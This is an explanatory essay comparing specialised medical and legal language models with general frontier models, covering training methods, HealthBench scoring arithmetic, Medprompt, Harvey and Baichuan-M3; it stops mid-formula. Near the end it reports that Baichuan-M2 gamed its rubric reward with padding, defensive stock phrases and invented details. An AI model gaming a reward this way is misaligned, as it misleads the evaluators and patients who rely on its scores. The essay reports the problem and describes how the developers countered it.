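# Specialised medical and legal language models against general frontier models in realistic conversations

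## How specialised models are made and what a realistic conversation test measures

A specialised language model is a general language model that developers have trained further on material from one field. Medicine and law have many such models because both fields have large literatures and professional exams that supply questions with answers. The question is whether the extra training still gives a model an advantage over a general frontier model (one of the strongest general-purpose models available at the time) when the test resembles a real consultation, where a person gives incomplete information out of order.

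People disagree about specialised models partly because the same model can do very well in one test and very badly in another. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that its family of models for Chinese law beat much larger general models across a wide range of legal tasks. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients and then write a legal memo. The version of LegalOne with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) came last, scoring 0.076 out of 1 for legal reasoning against 0.562 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both results can be right. DLawBench requires interviewing, it averages Chinese and US law although LegalOne's legal training text is all Chinese, and it compares a small model with some that are probably far larger. It is hard to tell which of these differences caused the low score.

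### From base model to specialised model

Every specialised model starts from a base model. For example, Google built MedGemma on Gemma 3, and LegalOne is built on Alibaba's Qwen3. "Base" here means only the starting point. Some developers start with a raw text predictor, and others with a model that already follows instructions and chats.

Continued pretraining repeats the way the base model first learned. The model sees a passage and, at each position, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, which amounts to minimising

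$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each training item is plain text, such as an article of a statute or a paragraph of a court judgment, with no question attached. Li and colleagues used about 100 billion tokens, 40% general text and 60% legal. They included general text because a model trained only on law tends to lose other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They still accepted some loss, and gave low priority to skills such as advanced coding.

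In supervised fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the developers want. A larger general model often writes those answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT-II, One-stage Training for Medical Adaption of LLMs*, gave ChatGPT a medical passage, had it write a question that the passage answers, and then had it write the reply with the passage as a reference. For example, a textbook paragraph on a drug's side effects could become a question about the drug and a reply.

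Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started from exam questions instead. One question describes a 51-year-old man with two months of worsening breathlessness, an irregular heart rhythm and a weakened, dilated left ventricle, and asks for the most likely cause. The known answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a persistently fast heart rhythm. GPT-4o reasoned through each problem, and a checker compared its answer with the known one. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4o tried again, for instance by backtracking or taking a new path. The smaller model then learned to reproduce the successful attempt, rewritten as one smooth piece of reasoning.

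In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer instead of learning from an example answer. A scoring rule rates it, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. HuatuoGPT-o1 received a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for answering without reasoning first. One of LegalOne's five tasks was to predict a court's judgment from the facts. A predicted prison term within 10% of the real one received full reward, so if the court gave 60 months, any prediction from 54 to 66 months counted as correct.

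Training differs from model to model. *InternLM-Law* (2024) describes two rounds of supervised fine-tuning that took eight hours on 64 graphics processors. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) describes a legal model trained on about 16,500 multiple-choice questions. The text-only MedGemma with 27 billion parameters had no extra medical pretraining, according to Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). It learned from medical text through distillation, a method related to supervised fine-tuning in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each next token. That text included 200,000 synthetic questions and about 200,000 other items. Only about 4,000 of the other items were health questions from consumers, and most of the rest came from exams.

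### Four things that go by the same name

MedGemma, HuatuoGPT, InternLM-Law and LegalOne have open weights, so anyone can download them and test them against their base models to see what the further training changed.

Developers do not release the weights of proprietary specialised models, such as Google's earlier medical systems Med-Gemini and Med-PaLM M. The MedGemma report compares MedGemma with these two systems by quoting previously published figures. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests behind such figures, or run the same tests on the base model without the specialised training.

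Search products such as OpenEvidence and Pathway (now DoxGPT) look up medical documents and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. That model may be a general one, and the seller need not disclose it. These products are also hard to test at scale. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who work for the maker of a rival product, limited their comparison in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* to 100 conversations because of usage limits and the manual work involved.

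The last kind is a general model in a professional interface. Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026) describes ChatGPT for Healthcare, which runs on GPT-5 models that OpenAI says were built for health care, so this kind is not clearly separate from the proprietary kind. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that, on one of OpenAI's own benchmarks, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the ChatGPT for Clinicians workspace and 48.1 outside it. The difference of about 11 points appears only in the workspace, so the 59.0 measures the model and workspace together.

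A poor result for LegalOne is therefore very weak evidence about a legal search product built on a frontier model. OpenEvidence's underlying model may never have had further training on medical text, so a good result for OpenEvidence cannot show that such training works.

### From exam questions to real people

Tests of these systems vary in realism. The least realistic are exam questions, which present a complete case with a handful of answer options, so a program can mark them. The options help models answer correctly. Chen and colleagues removed them from their HuatuoGPT-o1 items because they made guessing easy, and *ROUNDS* (2026) reports that seven models all did worse across five datasets without them. Exam questions are also public, and the MedGemma report raises the possibility that some have leaked into training data.

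A single open question has no answer options, so the model must respond in its own words. The answer is harder to guess and harder to mark, but someone has still collected and ordered the relevant facts beforehand.

In a more realistic test, the model reads a conversation written in advance and writes only the next turn. The test can reward a model for noticing that information is missing and asking for it. But nobody answers the question, so the test cannot show whether it was useful or how the model would have used the answer. The model also did not write the earlier replies, so the test cannot show whether its own early mistakes would build up.

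In a full interview, a second language model plays the patient or client from a case file, and the model under test has to draw out the facts, which is called elicitation. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 1,387 cases, both with the complete record in a single turn and through an interview of up to 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower in the interviews, and GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%. Because the cases were identical, the loss comes from the interviewing, and none of the simpler tests detects it. In *ROUNDS*, models also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis after a misleading suggestion that contained no new clinical evidence.

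But a simulated person's answers still come from a file. Although DLawBench varies the client's manner from cooperative to adversarial, the model acting as lawyer has only the conversation to work with and cannot inspect contracts or look up statutes.

The most realistic test is use by real people, and the best evidence that it differs from the next most realistic test comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios and had most of them consult one of three general models. When given the whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in roughly 66% to 73% of cases, and participants included one in their final answer in fewer than 34.5%. People who used a search engine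 or their own knowledge named a relevant condition more often than those who used the models.

Bean and colleagues also reran the experiment with simulated participants, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but did well on different scenarios from real people. The study's human participants were acting out ten scenarios rather than feeling ill, and the models it tested date from 2024 and were not specialised. Current models would probably score higher, but it is much less clear that simulated patients have become a good substitute for real ones.

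### How HealthBench turns an answer into a number

Open answers need a marking scheme, and the most widely used one in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to OpenAI, it contains 5,000 conversations and drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries. The conversations range from a single message to several turns, but all end with a user's message, so HealthBench tests only the model's next reply.

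Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative criteria describe bad behaviour. A model judge, which is a language model used for grading, decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. If $w_j$ is the value of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j z_j w_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

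The denominator counts positive points only. A perfect answer gets 1, and a bad enough one falls below zero.

Ravichandran and colleagues give an example. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that will not stop, and that the patient's blood pressure keeps dropping despite treatment. The rubric offers 10 points for an instruction to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for specific doses of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The answer they graded mentioned fluids, gave no doses and never told the clinician to call anyone:

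$$s = \frac{7 - 10}{10 + 7 + 8} = \frac{-3}{25} = -0.12$$

If the same answer had opened by telling the clinician to call the rapid response team, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. Omitting that line lowers the score by 0.80, because the answer misses the points for including it and also receives the penalty for leaving it out. That seems defensible for an emergency, but it means a model's average can depend heavily on a few habits of phrasing.

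Groups also compute the score differently, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps negative scores when averaging. If one answer scored −0.12 and a second scored 0.60, the average would be 0.30 by the first method and 0.24 by the second. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another method, which gives credit for avoiding each bad behaviour and adds those points to the denominator. This would turn the −0.12 into 7/35, or 0.20.

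Scores also depend on the judge model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares judges with physicians on 34 criteria that recur across HealthBench, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 reached 0.71, the average physician 0.65 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.62. A good judge therefore agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another, but 0.65 still leaves plenty of disagreement. Individual criteria can also be odd. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints part of the rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. The rubric gives 6 points for advice to text less and call more, which a sensible reply about posture could easily leave out.

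### Better than what?

A claim that a specialised model is "better" can rest on three different comparisons. Setting the model against its own base shows what the further training did. A general model of equal size is the right rival for a clinic that has to run its system on its own hardware. The frontier comparison matters to someone who can use any model on the market. The MedGemma report has figures for MedGemma 27B that show how far the answers diverge (all are percentages correct):

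| Model | Role in the comparison | Exam questions (MedQA) | Simulated interviews, exam cases | Simulated interviews, hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | specialised model | 87.7 | 56.2 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | its base, same size | 74.9 | 50.7 | 35.2 |
| OpenAI's o3 | frontier model of mid-2025 | 93.3 | 65.8 | 50.6 |

Medical training improves the score in every test in the table, yet a general model scores highest in all of them. How much the training helps is less certain than whether it helps. MedGemma used extra computation when answering the exam questions, which may account for some of its 12.8-point lead over Gemma, and its 5.5-point lead in the exam-based interviews amounts to about 12 cases out of 215.

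*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks. Medical models outperformed their general counterparts, but general frontier models took the top places.

Comparing models of equal size is fair only if they are also of similar age. In the HuatuoGPT-o1 tests, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.9 on a set of medical benchmarks, against 55.4 for the Llama 3.1 model it was built from. But at 70 billion parameters, the general Llama 3.1 averaged 70.3, higher than two older medical models, UltraMedical (66.4) and OpenBioLLM (67.0).

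## The case for general frontier models

Supporters of general frontier models expect them to keep overtaking specialised ones, as the general Llama 3.1 did with two older medical models of the same size. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT quoted in Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), explains that general models "often outperform smaller bespoke models" once they are large enough to take in material from specialist fields. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that early biomedical models such as BioGPT clearly gained from training on medical text, because models were small and computing power was limited. On this view, a much larger model has already been trained on a good deal of medical text and gains less from more of it.

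A general model's breadth should also help with the parts of a consultation that are not really medical or legal, such as working out what a muddled message means or explaining a risk without causing panic. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

Frontier developers also put a lot of work into conversation. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and that physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. The physicians look for replies that sound too confident, miss a warning sign or fail to ask for missing context, and OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics. MedGemma's medical training text, by comparison, included about 4,000 consumer health questions. Reviewed responses and training questions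 aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI has probably put in more effort. Ghassemi cautions that fluent, conversational answers give frontier models an advantage when doctors rank answers as a whole. Some of that advantage may come from style.

The last argument is that new general models come out quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared on 9 July, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A specialised model begun in the spring would have faced three new competitors from one company by the end of autumn. Further training can be quick, as InternLM-Law's was. The larger difficulty is that outside developers cannot download the strongest models' weights and have to start from whatever open model is available.

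These reasons are hard to test separately, because frontier models are broad, large, new and well practised in conversation all at once.

### Medprompt

The best-known early evidence came from exam questions. In November 2023, Nori and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested whether prompting alone could get GPT-4 to outperform Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine from its general PaLM 2. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with the researchers' prompting method, Medprompt.

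Medprompt changes GPT-4's prompt without changing the model's weights. In a preparation stage, GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in the exam's training set. The researchers discard every question that GPT-4 gets wrong, assuming that its reasoning is unreliable too.

One question describes a 22-year-old marathon runner with rib pain and asks which muscle would help correct a fault in how two ribs move during exhalation. GPT-4 wrote that the main muscle for this movement was missing from the options, then chose pectoralis minor, which attaches to the third to fifth ribs. The answer was correct, so the reasoning could serve as a worked example.

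The next step is to choose examples that resemble the new question. An embedding model turns each stored question into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. It does the same for the new question and finds the five nearest stored ones. The distance between a stored question's vector $v_q$ and the new question's vector $v_Q$ is

$$1 - \frac{v_q \cdot v_Q}{\lVert v_q \rVert \, \lVert v_Q \rVert}$$

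which is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. GPT-4 reads the five examples with their reasoning, then reasons through the new question and picks an option.

The final step corrects for GPT-4's tendency to favour certain positions in a list. Medprompt asks GPT-4 the question five times, shuffling the options each time, and takes the most frequent answer. If the reasoning leads to pectoralis minor, that muscle wins wherever it appears in the list, whereas a preference for option C spreads the votes across different muscles, because shuffling usually puts a different one there each time.

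Written reasoning added 3.4 percentage points on MedQA, and the examples and the shuffled voting added 2.2 each. These figures are approximate because they depend on the order in which the researchers added the steps. GPT-4 did better with reasoning it wrote itself (86.9%) than with reasoning that clinicians wrote for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%).

Nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine. It raised GPT-4's average score by 7.1 points on the medical datasets and 7.3 on eight others, which included law, accounting and nursing, compared with asking the bare question. The researchers also set aside a fifth of each medical dataset until the end, to check that they had not just tuned the prompts to questions they had seen. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the unseen questions and 90.6% on the rest.

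The claim that GPT-4 achieved the best result on all nine medical datasets is slightly overstated. GPT-4 tied with Med-PaLM 2 on one dataset, and its 0.2-point lead on another amounts to one question out of 500. When prompted with the five fixed examples instead of Medprompt, GPT-4 scored lower than Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine.

The study therefore shows that a strong general model with good prompting could beat a specialised model built on a different base. The researchers did not try Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2, so the study does not show how much the medical training helped. Medprompt also uses medical data, since its worked examples come from the exams' training questions. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a follow-up, acknowledges that fields such as medicine need more adaptation for real-world use, and presents Medprompt as a way to provide that adaptation while the model runs.

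Nori and colleagues cautioned that GPT-4 may have seen some of the exam questions during training. An earlier check had found no sign of memorisation, and GPT-4 had done about as well on questions behind a paywall, but neither result rules this out. They also warned that exams do not capture the range of real medical work. They did not test Medprompt on open-ended questions.

Much of the method would be hard to use in a consultation. Shuffling the answer options requires a multiple-choice question, which a patient does not provide, and picking the most similar past cases is difficult before anyone has established what is wrong. An exam score also does not predict the drop in accuracy that MedRoundsQA found when models had to obtain the facts by interview.

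### Health conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5

HealthBench, with its physician-written rubrics, comes closer to a consultation. OpenAI published these scores for its own general models, out of 100:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard subset | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

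The main score more than doubled. GPT-4o already did well on the criteria in the last column, which at least two physicians validated, so most of the improvement came on other criteria. The main version of GPT-5, which answers without long reasoning, scored 54.3 on HealthBench, 13 points below the version that reasons at length. That difference fits the claim that general reasoning ability helps with health questions, although the two versions may differ in other ways.

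Open models improved as well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, scored 57.6, nearly as high as o3 but almost ten points below GPT-5. The gap with GPT-5 gives some idea of the disadvantage for a developer who has to start from open weights.

This series is difficult to extend beyond GPT-5. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports that Astra scores 58.3 on HealthBench with OpenAI's new adjustment for answer length and 56.9 without it, both well below the much older GPT-5. Astra's shorter answers, which averaged 1,760 characters, are probably part of the explanation, since OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric. If so, some of the earlier rise in scores may also have come from models writing more.

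OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models, meaning that small differences between top scores no longer reflect differences in quality. It recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, for measuring further progress.

### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026. It keeps HealthBench's format, but the users are clinicians. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmark that incorporates it. OpenAI selected the cases from 15,079 conversations, according to Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) in *MDIA*. The cases cover care, paperwork and medical research, and some are attempts to provoke a bad answer. In 115 of the 525 cases, or 22%, the clinician has sent a follow-up message.

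The length adjustment works as follows. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters costs 1.47 points, so for an average length of $L$ characters

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2 and an average length of 3,185 characters. The penalty is about 3.5 points, which leaves 64.7.

Scores have risen quickly. The April figures below come from an OpenAI chart reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The September figures for OpenAI's models come from the Astra system card, and those for Claude and Gemini come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

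| Respondent | When OpenAI reported it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | September 2026 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 47.0 |
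| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | April 2026 | 43.7 |

The launch page gives Astra a score of 63.4, but OpenAI corrected the system card on 22 September after finding an error in how it had set up the test.

These results are good evidence for the argument from speed. In April, GPT-5.4 needed the ChatGPT for Clinicians workspace to reach 59.0. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 60.5 without it. If OpenAI calculated both scores the same way, the purpose-built professional product's advantage over the best plain model lasted about three months.

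OpenAI wrote both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and its September comparison used its own GPT-5.4 to grade Claude's answers. Its physicians also help define what its models should say, so the same idea of a good answer probably shapes both the training and the test. That would favour OpenAI's models over all others, specialised or general. But the bias cannot be overwhelming, since Claude Fable 5 finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

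Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for the health software company TietAI, used the benchmark to make a modern version of the Medprompt argument. They built a pipeline around Google's general Gemini models without changing the models' weights. One stage gathers evidence using 14 tools, such as medical databases and a drug safety check. Another sends the case to a reasoner for the relevant specialty, and later stages write and check the reply. The pipeline scored 62.7, against 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone.

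This is weaker evidence than the Medprompt study. Cruz and Rey-Blanco built reasoners for the specialties where the benchmark left the most room for improvement, then reported results on the same 525 cases. Their scoring formula also doesn't adjust for length, so their 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians may not be real. The score rose to 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of GPT-5.4, graded the answers.

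Some testing software passes only the user's last message to the model. A clinician might ask about a diet and then request a table of permitted foods, and the model would see only the request for a table. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score of an earlier version of the pipeline from 52.2 to 58.5 with no other change. A difference in test software can therefore affect scores more than the gap between two generations of model.

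Some of OpenAI's other tests, unlike either benchmark, continue after the model replies, with simulated users who discuss mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI scores these tests by the share of replies that comply with its safety policies, so the scores do not show how well a model diagnoses or takes a medical history.

### Harvey's change of models

The best commercial example is Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. In 2024 it published BigLaw Bench, a set of legal tasks with scoring criteria written by experts. Harvey said at the time that its proprietary models beat the leading general ones and completed 74% of the work in a finished, lawyer-quality answer.

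Harvey (2025) announced in May that it would add models from Anthropic and Google to the OpenAI models it already used. Seven models now outperformed the Harvey system it had originally tested, three of them from companies other than OpenAI. Harvey had optimised all seven for its own software, so the comparison did not test the models on their own. But the company said that general models had become much better at basic legal reasoning, so it could concentrate on carrying out tasks, using firms' own knowledge and working with users.

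Plain general models have continued to improve. Google (2025) reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.02% on BigLaw Bench. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that scores rose from 60% for the GPT-4o generation to 90% for the GPT-5 generation. If the scoring scale has stayed the same, a law firm can now get better results from a plain general model than from Harvey's proprietary models of 2024.

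It is less clear that Harvey abandoned a custom-trained model. Sacra's investment research piece *Harvey shifts to workflow orchestration* says Harvey "scrapped" its proprietary model after general models began to outperform it. Harvey's own announcement describes adding models but does not mention retiring one. A later Harvey statement, reprinted in Legal Support Network's *Why Harvey is multi-model by design*, calls using several suppliers a deliberate commitment and cites better results and resilience.

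Harvey's account seems fairly credible, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how far other firms' models have overtaken its own earlier system. But Harvey also sells access to those models, and it wrote the benchmark.

Harvey also found that general models have different strengths. Gemini 2.5 Pro was very good at legal drafting but weak at trial preparation, partly because it handled the hearsay rules poorly. Such weaknesses compound when a job has several steps. A model that completes 80% of the work at each of three steps completes only $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the whole. Harvey therefore sends different tasks to different models, which is a kind of specialisation even when every model is general.

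BigLaw Bench is also very different from a consultation. It measures whether a model can complete a defined task, such as sorting statements according to the hearsay rules, but not whether it can find out from a nervous client what happened.

### The missing competitors

The most serious objection to this evidence is that hardly any of these tests included a good specialised model. OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench charts show only OpenAI's models. Its September 2026 table adds Claude and Gemini but no medical model, and Harvey compared general models with its own older system. Med-PaLM 2 was a serious specialised competitor, but that comparison dates from 2023 and used exam questions. General models improved a great deal, from 32.0 to 67.2, but a medical model trained from the same base might have done better still.

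Some companies say they already have a better product. Corti's *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench* (2026) claims that the company's health-care system beat every major general provider on HealthBench Professional. The claim dates from May, before GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out. The result is also for a whole product, so it does not show whether specialised weights were responsible.

Supporters of general models can reply that these models also tend to win when specialised competitors take part. General frontier models took the top places in Medmarks, and in a disputed study from NYU Langone they beat two clinical search products. Supporters can also argue that strong specialised competitors are scarce because they are hard to build. A developer would need frontier-level weights, good medical conversations to train on and the money to repeat the training every few months, and few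 outside the largest laboratories have all of these. Hospitals choosing a system today can only choose among models that already exist.

The HealthBench results are useful to a hospital choosing a model, but they are weaker evidence on whether specialised training works. OpenAI's general models have also been improved using physicians' comments on hundreds of thousands of health responses. If those comments produced much of the improvement, the results are partly a success for medical training, applied to a frontier model instead of a smaller one.

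## The case for specialised models

Supporters of specialised models argue that practice at professional work still improves a model, and that most of the poor results come from models that are old, small or carelessly trained. Physicians' comments may have improved ChatGPT, which would support their case because they recommend the same sort of training. A model that has only practised exam questions will probably interview a patient badly, but that is weak evidence about how a model that has practised interviews would perform.

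Kardos-Nyheim (2026) argues in *How we built Thomson* that general capability is becoming abundant, since anyone can start from a strong open model, but that reliability a professional can check will stay scarce, because general progress does not produce it as a by-product. Kardos-Nyheim founded a start-up that Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, bought in 2024. The start-up's team then built Thomson Reuters' own model, Thomson.

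Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Lawyers negotiate indemnities hard in most commercial contracts, but an indemnity is almost never the main issue in a non-disclosure agreement. A model trained only on legal doctrine would flag the indemnity with equal urgency in both cases and waste a lawyer's time. Thomson Reuters therefore used lawyers fresh from commercial practice to teach the difference.

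Kardos-Nyheim accepts that catastrophic forgetting is a risk, and cites research by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that found models mainly got worse at following instructions. That would be a serious fault in legal work, where a client may want a particular format, jurisdiction or house style. Known remedies, such as LegalOne's use of general text, do not fully solve the problem. Thomson's developers trained it with the aim of keeping its general abilities, instead of accepting some loss. If they are right, the poor results of earlier specialised models were mostly due to how those models were trained.

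### Sorting legal text

The evidence for specialised training is strongest on narrow tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) assembled 260 legal text classification tasks for *Lawma*. Legal scholars need these classifications to study large numbers of cases, and have traditionally paid research assistants to produce them.

GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two strong general models of early 2025, generally fell short of the accuracy that legal work requires. Small models with light fine-tuning did far better, and usually needed only a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples to outperform the general models.

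This is probably because classification schemes contain conventions that are hard to guess. For example, if an appeal court overturns half of a judgment, a scholar has to decide whether the appellant won. A model fine-tuned on fifty labelled cases can learn how the scholar decides, while a general model has to infer it from a short instruction. Newer general models would probably score higher than GPT-4.5, but developers can also fine-tune newer small models.

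*Evaluating Customized vs. Generalist Transformer-based Models for Legal Contract Classification* (Singh, Karaca and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 legal models with nine general ones. The three tasks were to find unfair terms in online terms of service, sort contract provisions into 100 topics, and identify whether a lease clause creates an obligation, entitlement or prohibition for a party.

The most useful measure here is macro-F1. For each category, precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

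$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average over categories, so a rare kind of clause counts as much as a common one. The best scores were:

| Task | Best legal model | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair terms | Contracts-BERT, 83.4 | RoBERTa-large, 81.6 |
| Provision topics | Legal-BERT, 82.5 | RoBERTa-large, 83.6 |
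| Lease clauses | Legal-BERT, 78.0 | RoBERTa-large, 77.9 |

These figures show a small win, a loss and a near tie for the legal models, so Singh and colleagues' conclusion that legal models consistently outperform general ones is too strong. The better argument for the legal models is that they are smaller, with 110 million parameters each compared with 355 million for RoBERTa-large. Legal-BERT also beat the general BERT model of the same size on all three tasks, by 0.7 to 2.4 points.

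All nine general models were far below the frontier. The largest was Mistral 7B. SaulLM, a legal model with the same base architecture, beat it by only 0.2 to 1.5 points. The study therefore supports training small models on legal text, but it doesn't show whether a law firm should prefer one to GPT-6 Astra.

It also supports the complaint about careless training, since a model trained on legal text can evidently still do badly on contracts. Legal-BERT and Contracts-BERT were trained on about 354,000 and 76,000 legal documents respectively, yet did better on average than newer models of similar size trained on larger and more varied legal collections. Singh and colleagues think that court cases, legislation and patents diluted the contract language in those collections. PoL-BERT, a larger legal model, scored only 15.8 on the lease clauses.

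However, classification is as unlike a consultation as an exam question is. The model receives the whole passage and picks from a fixed list of labels, and its training examples closely resemble the test. Classification is useful for reviewing documents, but training on it gives a model no practice in deciding what to ask.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models*, Chan, Nanni and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to conversation. They fine-tuned Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 models to answer questions using the British health service's web pages about medical conditions. The training data included invented patient questions and worked reasoning generated by larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning substantially improved the models, and their accuracy approached that of frontier models.

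The frontier models still did better, but Chan and colleagues were designing for organisations that cannot send private data to an outside company. A slightly weaker model on their own computers may be the best one available to these organisations. Fine-tuning the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, took about 80 hours of processor time, which would be about five hours with 16 processors working together.

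### Practising on simulated patients

The Chinese company Baichuan has gone much further in training for the consultation itself. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that practised on simulated patients. These were based on anonymised medical records, with personalities and social backgrounds added. For example, an extrovert asks about treatment without prompting, and a patient short of money resists expensive options.

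Small patient simulators often revealed facts that the doctor should have had to ask for, contradicted the patient's file, or ended the conversation too early. The developers used one component to write the patient's reply, another to check it against the file, and a third to decide when the consultation was over. According to its developers, M2 scored above 32 on HealthBench's hard subset, which only GPT-5 had done before.

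Its successor, the 235-billion-parameter Baichuan-M3, is probably the best medical example of the approach that supporters recommend. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes the training in detail.

The simulated patients are more passive than M2's, because patients who took the initiative made conversations hard to reproduce. In 75% of training conversations, the model starts with no information and has to draw out the patient's history. In the other 25%, it joins partway through, just after the patient asks a question, often an anxious one about how serious the illness is. A patient with chest pain might ask whether it is a heart attack. The model has to answer and then return to taking the history.

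The simulator is not given the earlier part of those interrupted conversations, because it would start to copy the patient's style there and become less passive. Passive patients make training more stable, but they are probably easier to interview than real ones. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, simulated participants and real people did well on different scenarios, which is a reason to worry about this difference.

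The reward comes from a model judge and a rubric of the same kind as HealthBench's. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R_{\text{task}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i - \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Take an invented rubric for a patient with a severe headache. It gives 8 points for asking whether the pain began suddenly, 5 for asking about medicines and 3 for plain language, and it deducts 9 for reassuring the patient before asking about warning signs. Suppose the model asks about the onset in plain language but reassures the patient too early:

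$$R_{\text{task}} = \frac{(8 + 3 - 9) + 9}{8 + 5 + 3 + 9} = \frac{11}{25} = 0.44$$

The added 9 in the numerator keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Without the premature reassurance, the reward would be 20/25, or 0.80.

Models can exploit a fixed rubric. M2 had learned to earn points with padding, defensive stock phrases and invented details. M3's developers therefore used software to look for faults in high-scoring answers and propose new criteria, which human experts reviewed. A new criterion took effect only if the model was breaking it often, and was dropped once the model had stopped.

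### Rewarding each stage and checking facts

A single score for a long interview gives little information about which questions were useful. Baichuan divided the consultation into four stages: taking the history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and a conversation moves on to the next stage only if the work so far is good enough, so that the model doesn't practise diagnosing from bad histories.

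Within a conversation, the training also penalises individual exchanges, for instance when the model repeats a question. Several attempts at the same case form a group with an average reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The signal for one exchange is approximately

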